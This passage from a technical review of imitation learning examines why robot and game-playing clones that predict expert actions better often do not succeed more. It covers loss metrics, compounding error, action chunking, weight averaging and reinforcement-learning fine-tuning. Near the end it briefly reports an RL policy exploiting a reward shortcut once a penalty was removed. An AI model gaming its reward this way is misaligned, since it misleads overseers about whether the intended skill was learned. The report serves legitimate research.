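| Demonstrations per task | Reduction in action error from the larger model | Gain in success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 6 |
| 100 | 6% | 6 |
| 300 | 13% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 9 |
| 2,900 | 23% | 6 |

With 2,900 demonstrations, the larger model's advantage in prediction was more than four times as large as with 50, but its advantage in success was about the same. Enlarging the model further, to 1.5 billion parameters, did not consistently improve either measure.

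The paper suggests that the demonstrations were too alike. The kitchen benchmark creates thousands of demonstrations per task by transforming 50 human ones, so a larger model can copy the same few patterns more precisely without learning what to do when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but testing it would require demonstrations of recoveries or data from the policies' own rollouts. Alternatively, the remaining failures may be the hardest to remove.

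Action error may not show which of two similar policies is better, despite the correlation of −0.98 over such a wide range of policies. Doubling one model's history from five steps to ten reduced the error from 0.138 to 0.132, but it also reduced the success rate from 50.7% to 48.3%. This 2.4-point drop could be noise, since repeated tests of a single policy could differ by up to 4 points. However, it occurred in both training runs and resembles the harm from added history in the Grand Theft Auto V experiment.

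### Sixty times the data and the same deficit

In *KlaskTron-IL*, training clones on more data improved their predictions of the expert but not their results in the game. In the tabletop game Klask, two players each use a magnet under the board to move a peg and try to knock a ball into the other's goal. The expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained clones on 80,000 to 5 million of its decisions, with five training runs for each amount. They measured prediction with R², the share of the variation in the expert's commands that the clone's predictions accounted for.

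| Recorded decisions | Held-out R² | Deficit to the expert, goals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.44 | about 0.015 |
| 250,000 | 0.57 | about 0.015 |
| 1 million | 0.62 | about 0.015 |
| 5 million | 0.67 | about 0.015 |

The deficit is one goal in about 67 episodes. The clones with the most data touched the ball more often and reacted more to it, but this did not measurably improve the result.

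The paper attributes the flat deficit to errors that compound after collisions push the clone's peg into unfamiliar positions. Tests on a physical robot fit this explanation. In nine cases out of ten, the clone reached the ball again within 5.6 seconds of losing contact, compared with 3.4 seconds for the expert.

But the clone's network may also have been too small. It had two layers of 64 units, about 5,000 parameters, and the researchers used the same network for every amount of data. Even with 5 million decisions, it failed to predict a third of the variation in the expert's commands. Some of that third may be randomness in the expert's play, but a larger network, which the researchers did not test, might have predicted more of the variation.

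The clones may also have lacked information. The paper describes hiding all velocities from them during training, because velocities in the human recordings revealed the actions the clones had to predict. If velocities were also hidden in the scaling experiment, the clones couldn't tell which way the ball was moving, while the expert could.

The opponent can also push the game into unfamiliar situations even if the clone makes no mistake, and the researchers have not yet separated this effect from that of the clone's own errors. Each side scores only about once in every ten episodes. If each clone played 1,000 episodes, as in the paper's other tests, chance would typically shift the average for five clones by about 0.006 goals, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The experiment is good evidence that a large gain in R² need not produce a large gain in results, but it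 only weakly supports compounding error as the reason.

### Decisive moments disappear in the average

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) studied a task in which a robot arm picks up a chess king and puts it on another square, following an instruction such as "Move the king from e4 to a5." The demonstrations came from a program that controlled a simulated arm and made human-like errors on purpose. Kripner and Straka used 100 to 10,000 of its successful episodes to train π0.5, a large robot model that already had general training. They tested each resulting model in 1,000 simulated trials, enough to measure its success rate to within about 3 percentage points.

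After 165,000 training updates, the success rate was 10% with 100 demonstrations and 60% with 10,000. Held-out measures predicted success poorly. With 100 demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the success rate was zero, and then more than doubled as the success rate rose to 10%.

Action error did fall steadily during training, but it did not distinguish good models from bad ones. After about 79,000 updates it was between 22 and 24 millimetres for all five dataset sizes, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. (The comparison isn't quite direct, because the errors come from models before a final stage of training and the success rates from models after it.)

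This is probably because most of the average error comes from harmless differences. The program varied its speed and path between episodes, so a clone could be 20 millimetres from the recorded position for much of the movement and still arrive safely. The grasp allows far less error. On the real arm, a grasp a few millimetres off-centre topples the king, and in simulation the king toppled in about a third of all trials.

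*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured error only at such moments. An AI model marks the parts of each held-out demonstration that need precision, such as grasping or inserting an object. The method also smooths the clone's actions as they would be in a real rollout and allows for small differences in timing. For 27 models in a simulator with 49 tasks, these changes strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87. Most of the improvement came from selecting the critical moments.

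The ordinary error was most misleading when Huang and colleagues varied the amount of data. Among five models trained on 20% to 100% of the demonstrations, those with a higher error tended to have a higher success rate, with a correlation of +0.90. The new measure's correlation with success rate was −0.70. When the models differed only in how long they had trained, both measures ranked them perfectly by success rate.

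A small error can decide whether an agent succeeds. In a block-sorting task in *WorldToken*, one policy arranged the blocks correctly in 99 of 100 attempts but passed only 13, because it also had to press a button down by at least 5 millimetres. When it failed with the blocks in place, it typically pressed the button about half a millimetre. The researchers changed the training loss to favour pressing slightly further, and the new policy passed 95 attempts. The two versions also used different code, so the new loss may not explain the whole improvement.

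### Failures that never occur in demonstrations

Held-out data can also contain no examples of a failure. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) trained four kinds of model to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then compared their held-out errors with their results in 930 rollouts on a real arm. Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts, and the arm never moved in 96% of those 110.

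Each demonstration began with a short pause before the person moved the arm. During the pause, the correct prediction is to stay still, so a model that never starts gets a low error there, as in the red-light example. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. The held-out error got slightly worse despite this improvement, though the held-out recordings had changed too.

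For another model, SmolVLA, held-out error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (rank correlation −0.18), but strongly with success in the rollouts where the arm did start (−0.81).

These results come from one task in one laboratory, under dimmer light than in the recordings. The error comparison also favoured Diffusion Policy, because its score covered only the next 24 steps while another model's covered 100, and distant actions are harder to predict. But this can't explain why a model with a low error stayed still. In a different manipulation task, *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) found practically no correlation (+0.08) between a model's best held-out loss and how often it inserted an object after picking it up.

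### A loss that rises while the actions improve

For some robot models, the loss measures the quality of the action only indirectly. Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. In training, the network receives a recorded action with noise added and learns to remove the noise. The loss measures how well it does this, averaged over all noise levels.

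Cowling tracked this loss while training Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. On held-out demonstrations, the loss rose two- to fivefold, while the error of the finished actions stayed level when there were few training demonstrations and fell by up to 29% when there were 200. The proposed explanation is that, after long training, the network pulls any noisy action towards one it has memorised. The correct action in a new demonstration isn't among those, so many of the network's corrections are confidently wrong. The finished action is still a memorised one, but it suits the situation increasingly well as training continues.

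Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every one of these runs at the first saved model, a tenth of the way through training. The same effect may explain the rising loss in the chess study, which used π0.5. A fourth model, ACT, is trained to minimise action error directly, and its loss tracked that error throughout.

### Small changes in the weights, large changes in return

Even a well-chosen loss can fail to reflect differences that come from the training process. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Because the batches differ, the weights keep moving back and forth even when the average loss has almost stopped falling.

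In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) showed that this movement can greatly affect rollouts. They cloned experts that controlled simulated walkers. To make the task as easy as possible, they used a deterministic expert and simulator, gave the clone the same type of network as the expert, and recorded 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. On Walker2d, the held-out loss fell smoothly, but the return swung widely, sometimes from one update to the next.

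The swings continued even with fresh demonstrations at every update, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Larger networks and standard methods against overfitting did not remove them either. Larger batches and a falling learning rate reduced them, which suggests that the randomness of the batches was responsible. The clones also received their own previous action as an input, which may have strengthened the feedback.

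Block and colleagues explain the effect with a problem in which the clone must learn a single number. The clone's return is good if its number is within ε of the correct value and terrible otherwise, as when a walker leans slightly too far and falls. The loss is half the squared distance between the clone's number and noisy examples of the correct value.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, the learning rate is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. After long training, the clone's number still fluctuates around the correct value with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so it is over the cliff about 16% of the time. Its average loss is 0.5025, of which 0.5 comes from the noise in the examples. Removing the fluctuation would therefore lower the loss by only half a percent.

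A simple remedy is to average the weights over many updates. After each update, the averaged weights θ̃ move a small step towards the current weights θ:

new θ̃ = (1 − γ) · old θ̃ + γ · θ

With γ = 0.001 in the example, the averaged number has a standard deviation of about 0.02 and is over the cliff only about three times in a million. Averaging doesn't change how the network trains, because the averaged weights are a separate copy used for rollouts. In the walking experiments, averaging reduced the swings in every set-up and never lowered the return.

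The chess study found a similar effect in a much larger model. Kripner and Straka trained π0.5 on 10,000 demonstrations at a constant learning rate. A copy saved after about 149,000 updates succeeded in 29% of trials. When they continued training to 165,000 updates, success rose to 60% if the learning rate fell to zero and 49% if it stayed constant, so the lower learning rate accounts for about 11 points of the 31-point gain. Averaging the weights over the same final period gave 57%.

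The jump from 29% to 49% at a constant rate took only a tenth of the training run, which itself suggests large swings. But each figure comes from a single run, and Kripner and Straka did not directly test whether noise from small batches was the cause.

Scaling studies often compare models saved in the middle of training. Swings in return can then make one dataset or model size look better than another only because its model was saved at a temporary high. The Atari clones were trained at a constant learning rate, so these swings may explain some of the scatter in their returns.

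### Learning from success and failure directly

Because held-out measures had been unreliable, Kripner and Straka also tried learning from the outcomes of rollouts. They ran the model trained on 1,000 demonstrations for another 1,000 episodes, then trained the original π0.5 again on the demonstrations and rollouts together. A model trained on the demonstrations alone for the same number of updates succeeded in 30% of trials.

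- Adding only the successful rollouts gave 33%.
- Labelling each moment as better or worse than expected, then asking the model for the better kind of action, gave 30% to 31%. This follows a published method called RECAP.
- Labelling whole episodes as successes or failures gave 30%.
- Letting the expert program take over before an imminent failure, and training on the corrected episodes with RECAP's labels, gave 35%. On a second, easier set of trials, the same model did worse than the baseline, with 46% against 50%.

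Kripner and Straka also used reinforcement learning to train a small network to correct the model's actions, but this made no measurable difference in four attempts.

To produce the labels, they trained a separate network to score how well an episode was going. Given one successful and one failed episode, it scored the successful one higher about 85% of the time after only four seconds, before the arm had grasped the king. So even a measure that predicts success fairly well may not help train a better clone. The methods tested were simplified and lacked the special pretraining and human corrections of the original RECAP, so their failures don't show that learning from rollouts can't work.

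### When held-out loss is a usable guide

Log losses are comparable only when measured on the same recordings. Log loss is the sum of the expert's own unpredictability and the clone's divergence from the expert. When two clones are tested on the same recordings, the expert's unpredictability is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. On different recordings, a clone can appear to improve while copying the expert less well. Wang and Yang (2026) calculate an example in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*. When the same clone faces a new mix of situations, its divergence rises by 0.042, but the expert's unpredictability falls by 0.107, so the log loss falls by 0.065.

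The held-out demonstrations also need to match the training data in style. Huang and colleagues found weaker and less consistent correlations on two real-robot tasks where one group of people recorded the training demonstrations and another group recorded the held-out ones. A clone could have a high error on these tasks just because it moved like the first group.

Loss is most reliable as a guide to performance when the models being compared share a design and inputs, differ mainly in size or length of training, and rarely see the same example twice. The Atari, NetHack and driving results all come from comparisons within a single design. When data are limited and the model generates actions from noise, the error of the finished actions is a better guide than the loss. That error is a better guide still when measured at the moments that determine whether the task succeeds, using weights that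 have been averaged or trained with a falling learning rate.

Even when a lower held-out error goes with more success, it may add little to what researchers can already predict from the number of demonstrations. Within each of Cowling's models, the number of demonstrations tracked success at least as closely as the error did. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, error and success had no detectable relation. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations had errors within about 1% of each other, but the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, respectively.

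## What closes the gap that more demonstrations leave?

When a remedy works and more of the same demonstrations do not, its success hints at what the demonstrations lacked. Researchers have tried recording different demonstrations, having clones predict several actions at once, and letting clones learn from reward. Many of these experiments changed more than one thing, so some are stronger evidence than others.

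### More variety

Thousands of demonstrations can contain little variety. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured the effects of variety and quantity separately. The researchers used hand-held grippers to record people doing simple tasks, such as pouring water into a mug or placing a computer mouse on its pad. In the main experiment, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each place. They tested the clones only in new places with new objects, and human testers scored each stage of the task.

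The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of places, but followed no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. The score levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32, so about 50 per place were enough. In a related experiment that used the same object everywhere, adding places helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. On four tasks, clones trained on data from 32 places succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials. If the fitted law holds, a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 places, but six data points are too few to show whether the shortfall eventually stops shrinking.

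This fits the theory of rare situations. After 50 demonstrations in one kitchen, another demonstration there contains little that the clone hasn't seen. But the study tested how well clones cope with new surroundings, which is a different problem from falling short of an expert under the same conditions. AutoAscend's recordings already include a new dungeon in every game, and clones trained on those recordings still fall short.

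### Better use of the same images

Changing the model can also help when the demonstrations stay the same. On the pouring task, enlarging the part of the model that processes images raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then 0.90. Enlarging the part that generates actions did not help, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 from smallest to largest. The image network also needed earlier training on other pictures, and the score was 0.03 when it started from random weights.

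Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, found similarly large effects with 7,000 hours of robot data. One of their models compressed each camera image into a single vector and succeeded in 11.8% of trials at throwing bottles into a bin. A version that could access several parts of each image succeeded in 38.9%, and a different pretrained image network raised this to 73.5%. The first model probably did worse because it discarded details that the cameras had captured, which more demonstrations would not have restored.

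The same changes did not help on every task. The version that did best with bottles did worst of the three at loading a dish rack. None of the six designs compared succeeded at turning mugs the right way up in more than 2% of trials. Allshire and colleagues write that complex skills need further rounds of training, such as DAgger.

### Recordings of the expert off course

An alternative to DAgger is to disturb the expert's actions at random while recording the ones it intended. This takes less work because nobody has to run the clone while collecting data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* trains the clone on a mixture of these disturbed episodes and ordinary ones. The expert stays the same, unlike in the experiments of Song and colleagues.

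Even random disturbances concentrate the recordings on the deviations that matter, because they enter the system through actions, just as the clone's mistakes do. If the system amplifies a certain kind of deviation, the disturbances produce large deviations of that kind, and the recordings contain many corrections for it. The clone's mistakes do little harm where the disturbances have little effect.

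The clone's deviation from the expert's trajectory is provably bounded if the expert can bring the system back after a small disturbance, and if the expert's actions and the system's responses both change smoothly. For disturbances of size σ and a horizon of H steps, the total squared deviation is at most H/σ² times the clone's total squared prediction error on the mixed recordings, up to constants. The bound therefore grows linearly with the horizon rather than exponentially. Larger disturbances tighten the bound, but only up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system is.

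Mixing disturbed and undisturbed episodes matters because disturbances can shift the average path as well as spread the episodes around it. A clone trained only on disturbed episodes might have no examples of the expert's normal path, and its error there could persist however many episodes it had.

In experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, random disturbances worked about as well as DAgger and as DART, which shapes the disturbances to resemble the clone's own errors. Recording the intended actions as labels improved the clone, but recording the disturbed ones was catastrophic. Once there were enough disturbed episodes, the share of ordinary ones made little difference. On the simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than random disturbances because a poor clone's rollouts were not very informative.

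These results support compounding error as the cause of the gap in such tasks. The expert, the network and the inputs stayed the same, and the improvement came from demonstrations in which the expert corrected small deviations. The paper cautions that random disturbances may be unsuitable for delicate work on a real robot.

### Recoveries compared with ordinary successes

People can also demonstrate recoveries on purpose. *EgoRecovery* (2026) compared such demonstrations with ordinary ones by training robots on 50 successful robot episodes, 50 robot recoveries and between 200 and 800 human episodes. Adding human recoveries improved the robots' recovery more directly than adding ordinary human successes did. But increasing the number of ordinary human episodes from 200 to 800 still raised the average initial success rate from 55.0% to 73.8%.

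Recorded human recoveries could not fully replace those recorded on the robot. When there were only 20 robot recoveries, adding more human ones did not bring the robots up to the level they reached with 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones.

Recovery demonstrations can start from mistakes that the clone wouldn't make, but *RaC* (2025) collects them from the clone's own rollouts. When the clone gets into trouble, a person takes over, gets the robot out of it and demonstrates the correction, and then the episode ends. Only the person's part of the episode joins the dataset and counts towards the budget. If the clone needs no help, the whole episode joins the dataset but doesn't count towards the budget. Any comparison of corrections with "the same amount" of ordinary demonstrations therefore depends on whether "amount" means human effort or recorded data.

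### Predicting several actions at once

With action chunking, the clone predicts the next k actions and executes some or all of them before taking a new observation. This can help even when data are unlimited, as they were for Park and Levine's robot clones.

The 2025 paper on chunking and exploratory data explains why a robot can do better when it ignores its cameras for half a second. A clone can destabilise a stable system by reacting wrongly to small deviations, as in the two-system example of Simchowitz and colleagues. While the clone is executing a chunk, it can't react, so deviations have time to fade.

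Suppose a deviation shrinks by 20% per step if the clone doesn't react, but each time the clone looks, its reaction multiplies the deviation by 5. If it looks at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 5 × 0.8, or 4, per step. If it looks once every eight steps, the deviation is multiplied by 5 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.84, over each eight-step chunk, so it shrinks. Eight steps is the shortest chunk that achieves this. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the reaction's strength, so a reaction ten times as strong would need chunks of 18 steps.

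*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves a more general version for smooth policies. If the chunks are long enough, the clone's total squared deviation is at most a constant times its prediction error, however long the episode lasts. The proof also assumes that the clone's policy would be stable in the version of the system that its predictions imply.

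Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a separate controller moves the arm to them. HalfCheetah does not meet it, and naive chunking was disastrous there, because feedback is essential when deviations grow by themselves.

The paper also tested chunking on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated assembly task. The expert was a trained network that always took the same action in the same state, and the clone could see the complete state. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, but predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action did not. Hidden information and human habits can't explain this result, because the test excluded both.

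### Acting on old observations

Lazzati and colleagues tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. On one set of 90 tasks, these policies did at least as well as chunking. The table adds results from other simulated tasks. In its last column, the policy picks a new delay at random for each action.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
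|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay provides most or all of chunking's benefit on most of these tasks, which again counts against the idea that chunking works by reducing the number of decisions.

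Older observations help partly because people don't react only to what they currently see. On Libero-90, the observation that best predicted the person's action was ten steps (half a second) old. In one task, people paused for several steps after reaching a drawer handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. The scene hardly changed during the pause, so the current image alone didn't show a clone when to start pulling. An image from before the pause contained that information.

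But human timing explains at most part of chunking's benefit. Across the tasks, that benefit had little relation to how much older observations improved the predictions. In some tasks, old and new observations predicted the person's actions about equally well, and chunking still helped a lot.

Compounding error can explain such cases. Suppose the system carries a deviation of size d forward without amplifying it, and the clone's reaction adds at most another d. A clone that reacts to the current state can double its deviation at every step, or multiply it by 2^H over an episode of H steps. A clone that executes k actions from a single observation adds at most d at each of those k steps, so the deviation grows by at most a factor of k + 1 per chunk and (k + 1)^(H/k) overall. With H = 100 and k = 20, the worst case falls from about 10³⁰ to about 4 million. Lazzati and colleagues prove that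 the same upper bound holds for a delayed policy, because an older observation contains less of the clone's accumulated error. Both numbers are far too large to describe a real robot, but the matching bounds mean that the theory gives chunks no advantage over a delay in these systems.

On Robomimic, a fixed delay helped, but less than chunking did, and the gap was clearest on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this gap to ensembling, which means combining several imperfect predictors so that their errors partly cancel. A model that predicts chunks learns to predict each action from many earlier moments, but a fixed delay uses only one of these predictions. A random delay uses all of them, and it nearly matched chunking. On three tasks with a real robot arm, a random delay did at least as well as chunking, while a fixed delay generally did worse.

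If this is right, a deliberate ensemble should help further. Lazzati and colleagues trained several chunking models from different random starting weights and combined them, which raised success from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport and from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang. The demonstrations had not changed, so part of the original gap came from the errors of a single trained network.

The experiments above used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, but performance improved significantly when the researchers treated blocks of five actions as one. People probably adjust their movements only a few times per second, so at high rates several successive actions belong to a single decision. If so, it does seem to matter that the clone chooses them together.

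### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning gives a clone practice in situations it reaches by itself, along with a reward that reflects which mistakes matter. *PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated arm that had to touch four regions along the inner edge of a rubber ring, whose position varied by up to 2 centimetres. A clone with 800 successful demonstrations touched all four regions in 60% of trials. With 1,600, it did so in 66%, a difference of three successes in 50 trials, which could be chance.

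Pang and colleagues then trained the 800-demonstration clone further with reinforcement learning. It earned points for each new region and for finishing, and lost points for taking too long, moving jerkily or pressing too hard. Further penalties kept it from changing too much at once or moving far from the original clone's actions. The resulting policy succeeded in all 50 test trials. On another assembly task, the same method raised success from 51.2% to 98.2%.

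The improved policy had the same camera views and joint readings as the clone, and almost the same network, so neither the inputs nor the size of the network can explain why the clone failed at the ring. The clone more likely lacked practice in recovering from its own errors, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of practice and reward. DAgger would have provided the practice without a reward, but the study did not test it.

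Reinforcement learning reduced excessive force as well as raising the success rate. In one collision, the clone pushed the arm into the table with a force of 8,452.5 newtons, against a safety limit of 60. After reinforcement learning, the highest force was 120.9 newtons, and the share of readings above the limit fell from 4.6% to 0.1%. The forces fell partly because the reward directly penalised excessive force, while the cloning objective did not.

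Inputs may matter more in a third task, where the probe returns to the centre of the ring after each touch. The next move depends on which regions the probe has already touched, but the view from the centre looks much the same each time. A clone trained on 800 demonstrations succeeded in only 37% of trials. A memory of earlier steps would be a more obvious remedy than more demonstrations.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim et al., 2026) compared behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning on nine-second traffic scenes. The clone improved with more data until it levelled off at about 20,000 scenes. The reinforcement learning policy used at most 10,000 scenes, had far fewer collisions and covered 99% of the distance to its goal. It had already overtaken the clone in progress towards the goal after 1,000 scenes.

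This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The two policies had different networks, and the clone received five moments of history while the other policy received one. The original recordings also lacked the drivers' actions, so the researchers had to calculate them from the cars' movements, which may have introduced errors into the clone's labels. The number of scenes is also a poor measure of experience, because a policy can practise repeatedly on the same scene.

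Learning from rollouts can also fail, as it mostly did in Kripner and Straka's chess-king task.

### Forgetting what the clone knew

Reinforcement learning can destroy the skills that made the clone a good starting point. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) started with the first NetHack scaling study's LSTM clone, which scored just over 5,000 points as a human Monk. When they trained it further with ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its score, its play got worse and did not recover.

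The clone rarely left the first level of the dungeon, so at first it practised almost entirely there. Each update adjusted the network for the first level, but the same weights also controlled its play on deeper levels. Without practice on those levels, the clone forgot what it had learned about them from AutoAscend. Wołczyk and colleagues call this an imperfect cloning gap, because a more accurate clone would have reached the deeper levels from the start.

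They tried three ways of preserving the clone's skills:

- Kickstarting penalises the policy for departing from the original clone's action probabilities in the situations that the policy reaches.
- Rehearsal applies a similar penalty in situations from the expert's recorded games.
- The third method penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the original clone.

Kickstarting worked best, raising the score to more than 10,000 points (10,588 in the later comparison by Tuyls and colleagues). Rehearsal also beat the original clone, but the third method did poorly.

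The same network with the same inputs roughly doubled its score. It also beat the later transformer clone, whose inputs included the inventory. So missing information did not limit the LSTM to 5,000 points, even if it kept the LSTM from predicting AutoAscend's actions accurately.

### Higher scores by other means

A policy that learns from reward can surpass the expert or abandon its methods, so a higher score doesn't show that the policy has recovered the expert's behaviour. The evidence from NetHack is mixed. After kickstarting, the way the policy explored the dungeon became more like AutoAscend's, but the policy struggled to retain AutoAscend's skill at Sokoban, levels where the player pushes boxes into place. Solving these levels provides valuable equipment but no immediate points, and early practice didn't include them. Rehearsal retained the skill better, because the policy kept training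 on AutoAscend's recorded games, which included solutions to the puzzles, but it led to a lower overall score.

Pang and colleagues produced a clearer case by removing every reward except the bonus for touching all four regions. With their usual penalties, the policy still reached 100% success and followed the edge of the ring, much like the demonstrations. When they removed the penalty on large changes between updates, the policy found a shortcut and touched several boundaries directly. Its success rate over recent attempts peaked at 88.5% and ended at 72.7%. Someone who saw only these rates might think the policy was relearning the original skill.

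A policy can also score well despite a poor grasp of the task. When Jeon and colleagues randomly removed other cars from their scenes, which should have made driving easier, the policies drove worse. They apparently relied on cars that should not have affected their decisions. In near-collisions, they often responded too late to the cars that mattered.

Penalties for departing from the clone can prevent both forgetting and shortcuts, but they also preserve the clone's faults. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that if the original policy is poor, such penalties can stop it from improving.
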